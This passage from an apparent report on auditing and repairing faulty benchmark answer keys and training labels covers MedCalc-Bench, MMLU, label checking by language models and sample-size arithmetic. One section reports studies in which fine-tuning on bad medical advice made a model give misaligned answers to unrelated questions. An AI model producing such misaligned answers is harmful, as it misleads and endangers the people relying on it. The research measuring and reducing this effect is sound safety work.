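Hard questions cause the opposite problem, because strong models can agree on a wrong answer. The item response method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel treat the answer key as correct, because experts wrote the questions and two other experts had to answer each one correctly. On these six, weak models seem to have guessed almost at random and were sometimes right, while stronger ones chose a plausible wrong option. A wrong answer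 key would produce the same pattern. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which screens benchmarks in a related way, likewise uses its flags only to choose items for review. Someone who can solve the problem independently still has to decide whether the answer key is wrong.

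## Auditing and repairing references with independent evidence

Confident learning and similar methods produce a list of suspect references, but someone still has to find out which are wrong. An *audit* does this by checking references against evidence from outside the process that produced them, such as a published formula or a calculation by a doctor who has not seen the stored answer. Developers then have to decide how to repair the errors.

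### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions cover 55 calculators. Its creators used GPT-3.5 to match notes to calculators and GPT-4 to extract details such as age and blood values, then calculated the stored answers with their own Python scripts.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked these answers in three phases. They first gave five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each test question, its stored answer and the details that GPT-4 had extracted. Each copy reviewed every answer using web search, and 279 answers (26.6%) were flagged by at least four copies. A physician picked seven of these cases from his own specialty and agreed with the model's assessment in all seven.

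In one case, GPT-4 had apparently read a haemoglobin value as albumin, which gave a physiologically impossible number. In another, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one component twice. In a third, the question required a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

A reviewer who sees the stored answer may simply accept it, so in the next phase Gemini received only the note and the question. Five copies calculated each answer from scratch, and Ye and colleagues kept a result if at least four agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new answers to 887 test questions. Of these answers, 220 differed from the stored answer by more than 5%. In another 66 cases, the copies concluded that the note did not allow a calculation. Together, these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

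Ye and colleagues say that at least 27% of the answers are likely wrong or impossible to calculate. They treat this figure as a minimum because the 160 questions without a new answer are probably harder. But they count every conflict between an old and a new answer as an error in the old one, so 27% is a minimum only if Gemini rarely made mistakes.

To check this, three physicians on the research team calculated the scores for 50 cases in which the old and new answers differed greatly. Each case went to one physician, who saw neither answer. The new answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases (74%) and the old ones in 10 (20%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 60–84% and 11–33%. If the old answers were right in 20% of all 286 conflicts, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. Any errors among the other 761 questions would add to that total, but no physician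 checked those.

Physicians can also make mistakes or disagree, and a single opinion per case can't reveal this. Their comments suggest that some questions have no single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, but the question doesn't specify which day to use. Other questions depend on which version of a guideline is used. For example, doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to equivalent amounts of morphine. Under an older American guideline, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 milligrams a day by 12, while the current guideline uses 4.7. A daily dose of 70 milligrams converts to 840 milligrams of morphine under the old rule, which some states still appear to use, and 329 under the current one.

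Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, instead compared the code of all 55 calculators with published medical sources and found more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelt variable name, one script gave no points for liver disease to any patient who had it. The code for the 2021 kidney equation used 0.7 instead of 0.9 as a constant for men. For the 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, this error would lower the estimate from 58 to 43. Checking 55 formulas takes much less work than checking 11,100 answers, and correcting one formula can repair hundreds of answers. But this kind of audit can't find a blood value that GPT-4 misread.

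### Training on the old and new answers

Ye and colleagues also measured how much the errors harmed training. They trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the old answers and the other for matching Gemini's new ones, and kept everything else the same.

On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy with the old answers averaged 38.4% and the copy with the new answers 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. On all 887 test questions with new answers, the scores were 62.6% and 71.4%, a difference of 8.7 points before rounding.

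Both results probably overstate the benefit for a typical question. The 50 cases came from the largest conflicts between old and new answers, where the choice of answer matters most. The larger test used answers from the same Gemini procedure as the training set, so a model could raise its score by learning Gemini's mistakes. On other medical tests, the advantage was about 1 point.

The result is also less precise than the 95% interval Ye and colleagues give, 10.6 to 16.6 points, suggests. That interval seems to reflect variation between checkpoints, the saved stages of the two training runs. In a test of 50 cases, 13.5 points is about seven cases, so a different choice of patients could change the result considerably. Still, the experiment is unusually direct evidence that repairing an answer key helps, because only the key differed. It is weaker evidence about references that doctors write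 themselves, since GPT-4 had helped to produce the old ones.

### Twelve models against the MMLU answer key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement between models to find the MMLU errors mentioned earlier, which they reported in a preprint of 1 December 2026. They gave the 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes reports that in 69 cases all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them.

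One question asked how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect American net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both would fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. They were right, because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

The 63 errors are 1.2% of all the questions. This is a lower bound on the error rate because it excludes every error on which at least one model agreed with the key or chose a different wrong answer.

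Yue and Vance could estimate how many errors their method misses because an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys. The models unanimously rejected only 34 of those, or 40%. If the method also catches 40% of the errors that nobody had found before, the 63 it caught imply a total of about $63/0.4 \approx 158$, or 2.9% of the questions. This is a rough guess, and the true number is higher if the errors that experts noticed are also easier for models to detect.

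### Language models as label checkers

Requiring unanimity produces few false alarms but misses many errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the probabilities that four language models gave to each label, using four prompts. In the datasets they checked, each item pairs a source text with a statement, and the label records whether the source supports the statement. One source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset wrongly labelled the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as unsupported.

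They drew 160 random items from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which the models disagreed with the label, without seeing either answer:

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
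| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Because the items were chosen at random, these rates apply to the whole datasets, unlike a rate measured only among suspected errors. But they omit any errors that the models shared with the original annotators. Dividing the third column by the second shows that the label was wrong in only 28% to 62% of the disputes, so replacing every disputed label automatically would have been a mistake. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

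### When auditors share errors

Adding more models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often in these cases, even if they came from different companies.

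Suppose one model writes a set of references and another audits them. If the auditor also answers half of the questions with wrong references incorrectly, and its answer matches the reference in 60% of those cases, it will confirm 30% of the errors. If its wrong answers were random, it would confirm 17%.

The 60% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kim, Garg and colleagues treated the MMLU key as correct. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the calculation counts them as sharing an error. This affects accurate models most, since faulty keys cause a larger share of their apparent failures.

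Shared errors also limit majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question on a test of Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Outside evidence can sometimes overturn a false consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions from three medical tests where all eight candidate answers agreed. According to the answer keys, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. In one experiment, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers. Adding documents with evidence against the answer reversed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Most of the wrong answers remained unchanged, so an auditor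 with access to documents can still confirm a bad reference.

The MedCalc-Bench audit used a vote among five copies of Gemini, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such a vote can't catch a scoring rule that all the copies misread. The physicians' calculations provided a check that didn't depend on Gemini, but only for 50 cases.

### Expert errors and "audit, then score"

Experts can be poor auditors too when the work is long and tedious. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of the claims, because they had planted errors in 120 and confirmed the other 23 against a cited source. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, even though they knew that the task contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on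 passing them. If the scoring distinguished only between supported and unsupported claims, they must have missed at least 33 planted errors.

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called *audit-then-score*, in which experts judge arguments instead of working alone. Each stored verdict comes with a written reason. When a model under test disagrees with a verdict, it must submit its own verdict and evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the stored verdict if the model's case is stronger. The researchers score the model only after this audit, using the updated verdicts.

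In three rounds with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the 143 claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for the first of these rounds correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
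| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the good corrections and resisted most of the bad ones. But they corrected none of the 16 claims on which the model was also wrong. Some of these improved only when a stronger model supplied better evidence. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones once someone points them out.

The experts spent 65.5% of their time on the original verdicts and the rest on the three rounds of auditing. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes gave almost the same final accuracy as auditing all of them, 89.5%, while auditing one quarter gave 76.2%. Because repeated updates could adapt a benchmark to the tendencies of the models used to challenge it, Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

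The same procedure could work for training references. Developers would probably want a separate model to raise the challenges, since some answers from the model being trained are supposed to change.

### Why an audit needs a random sample

Checking the references that models disagree with is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common errors are, as the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro illustrated. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied questions about photographs, each of which ten people had answered. It counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. The official answer was disputed for 53% of the questions that every model failed, but for only 13% of all questions.

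*From Small to Large* (2026) added a random control group to an audit of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 445 questions on which leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had missed, and, as the control, 60 random questions that all 12 had answered correctly. The researchers mixed the groups so that the auditor couldn't tell them apart. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the answer key, re-examined every objection. Objections survived for 60 of the 445 disputed questions, 65 of the 107 missed questions, and none of the 60 control questions.

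Finding no errors in 60 questions doesn't prove that there are none. If 4.9% of such questions had faulty keys, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty keys about 5% of the time, since $0.951^{60} \approx 0.05$. The models and the auditor might also share some errors.

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$ at 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

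references. If the true rate is around 5% and a margin of 2 points is good enough, $n = 3.84 \times 0.0475 / 0.0004 \approx 456$. A margin of 1 point requires about 1,825. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dataset, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

Developers can combine both kinds of review. Suppose models dispute 1,000 of 10,000 references, and experts check them all and find 400 errors. The experts also check 300 random references from the remaining 9,000 and find 6 errors, or 2%, which suggests about 180 errors among the 9,000. The estimated error rate is then 5.8%, compared with 4% if they had checked only the disputed references. Allowing for chance in the sample of 300, the rate could be from about 4.7% to 7.9%.

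These calculations assume that the auditors are always right. If they detect a share $s$ of the wrong references and mistakenly reject a share $f$ of the correct ones, the rate they report will be

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If 5% of references are wrong ($p$), and auditors catch 80% of the errors ($s$) but wrongly flag 3% of the correct references ($f$), they would report an error rate of 6.9%. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than missed errors. Developers can estimate $s$ and $f$ by hiding references with known answers in the sample, as Huang and colleagues did, provided those references are about as difficult as the rest.

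### Choosing a repair

An audit may find that a reference has a clear correction, that the question has no answer or that several answers are defensible. In the group of 445 questions in *From Small to Large*, only 4 of the 60 surviving objections concerned a plainly wrong reference answer, and 2 concerned an outdated one. Replacing the answer would not repair most of the 60 cases, because in 15 another option was equally defensible and in 39 the question was ambiguous or flawed.

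The right repair also depends on the training method:

| Result of the audit | Demonstration | Preference pair | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | Rewrite the answer | Swap the ranking | Replace the key |
| No possible answer | Explain what information is missing | Rank a reply that says so first | Reward "unknown" |
| Several valid answers | Explain the alternatives | Record a tie | Accept any of them |

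Ye and colleagues recommend keeping unanswerable questions and changing the answer key to "unknown", so that a model is rewarded for recognising them. In their training set, "unknown" made up 5.7% of the new answers. A model could learn to avoid difficult questions this way, but only if the key wrongly accepts "unknown" for questions that have an answer. Similarly, a key that accepts several answers can reward mistakes if some of those answers are wrong.

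Deletion is the simplest repair and works for all three training methods. It makes sense when nobody can establish the right answer, but deleting every disputed reference would also remove many correct answers to difficult questions. Deletion also doesn't make the rest of the dataset reliable. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) repeated its analysis without 14 questions that reviewers had found faulty, but notes that this does not validate the answer keys nobody had reviewed.

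Whether an automatic correction is better than deletion depends on how often the correction is right. Suppose a dataset has two possible labels, and 70 of 100 flagged labels are wrong. Reversing all 100 gives 70 right labels and 30 wrong ones, while deleting them gives up those 70 right labels to avoid the 30 wrong ones. When Nahum and colleagues trained classifiers on repaired data, reversing labels worked better than deleting them if the language models were very confident the labels were wrong. When the researchers chose which labels to change at random, deleting them did less harm than reversing them.

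### Correcting harmful advice instead of deleting it

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two repairs on data that causes emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. Epifano selected a quarter of the bad examples at random and either deleted them or had a language model replace the advice with a correct answer to the same question. Qwen2.5-14B then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at these rates:

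| Share of bad examples repaired | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

One likely reason is that deletion left the model without any good medical advice to learn from. After Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples, all the remaining medical examples were bad, whereas after correction a quarter of the medical examples were good. Correction also improved the model's answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.5 points for deletion.

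Part of the benefit came from adding correct advice rather than correcting particular examples. When Epifano deleted the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%. Rewording bad advice without correcting it didn't help.

Correction also did better than deletion with a second model and with bad financial advice. But each comparison used only three training runs per condition, all the runs trained a very small set of added parameters, and half of the data was deliberately harmful advice. If 2% of an answer key is wrong and the errors are scattered, the model can still learn the right answers from the other references, and deletion may work almost as well. Correction should matter more when every reference on a topic follows the same wrong rule, because deleting them all would leave the model with no references on that topic.

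### Errors that outlast the repair

Repairing a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions whose answers had changed when an official text was corrected. The models gave neither version in 57% of their answers. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time. For example, all five said that a test for plastics in contact with food was optional, although a correction to the EU regulation had made it mandatory.

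Epifano continued training the misaligned models on 1,712 corrected medical answers, which lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same amount of training on ordinary conversations lowered it to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original questions, so developers may not need to know which examples caused the misalignment.

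Old copies of a dataset can also stay in use. MedCalc-Bench's creators began publishing corrected versions in November 2025. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the original version gave much closer results than a corrected one.
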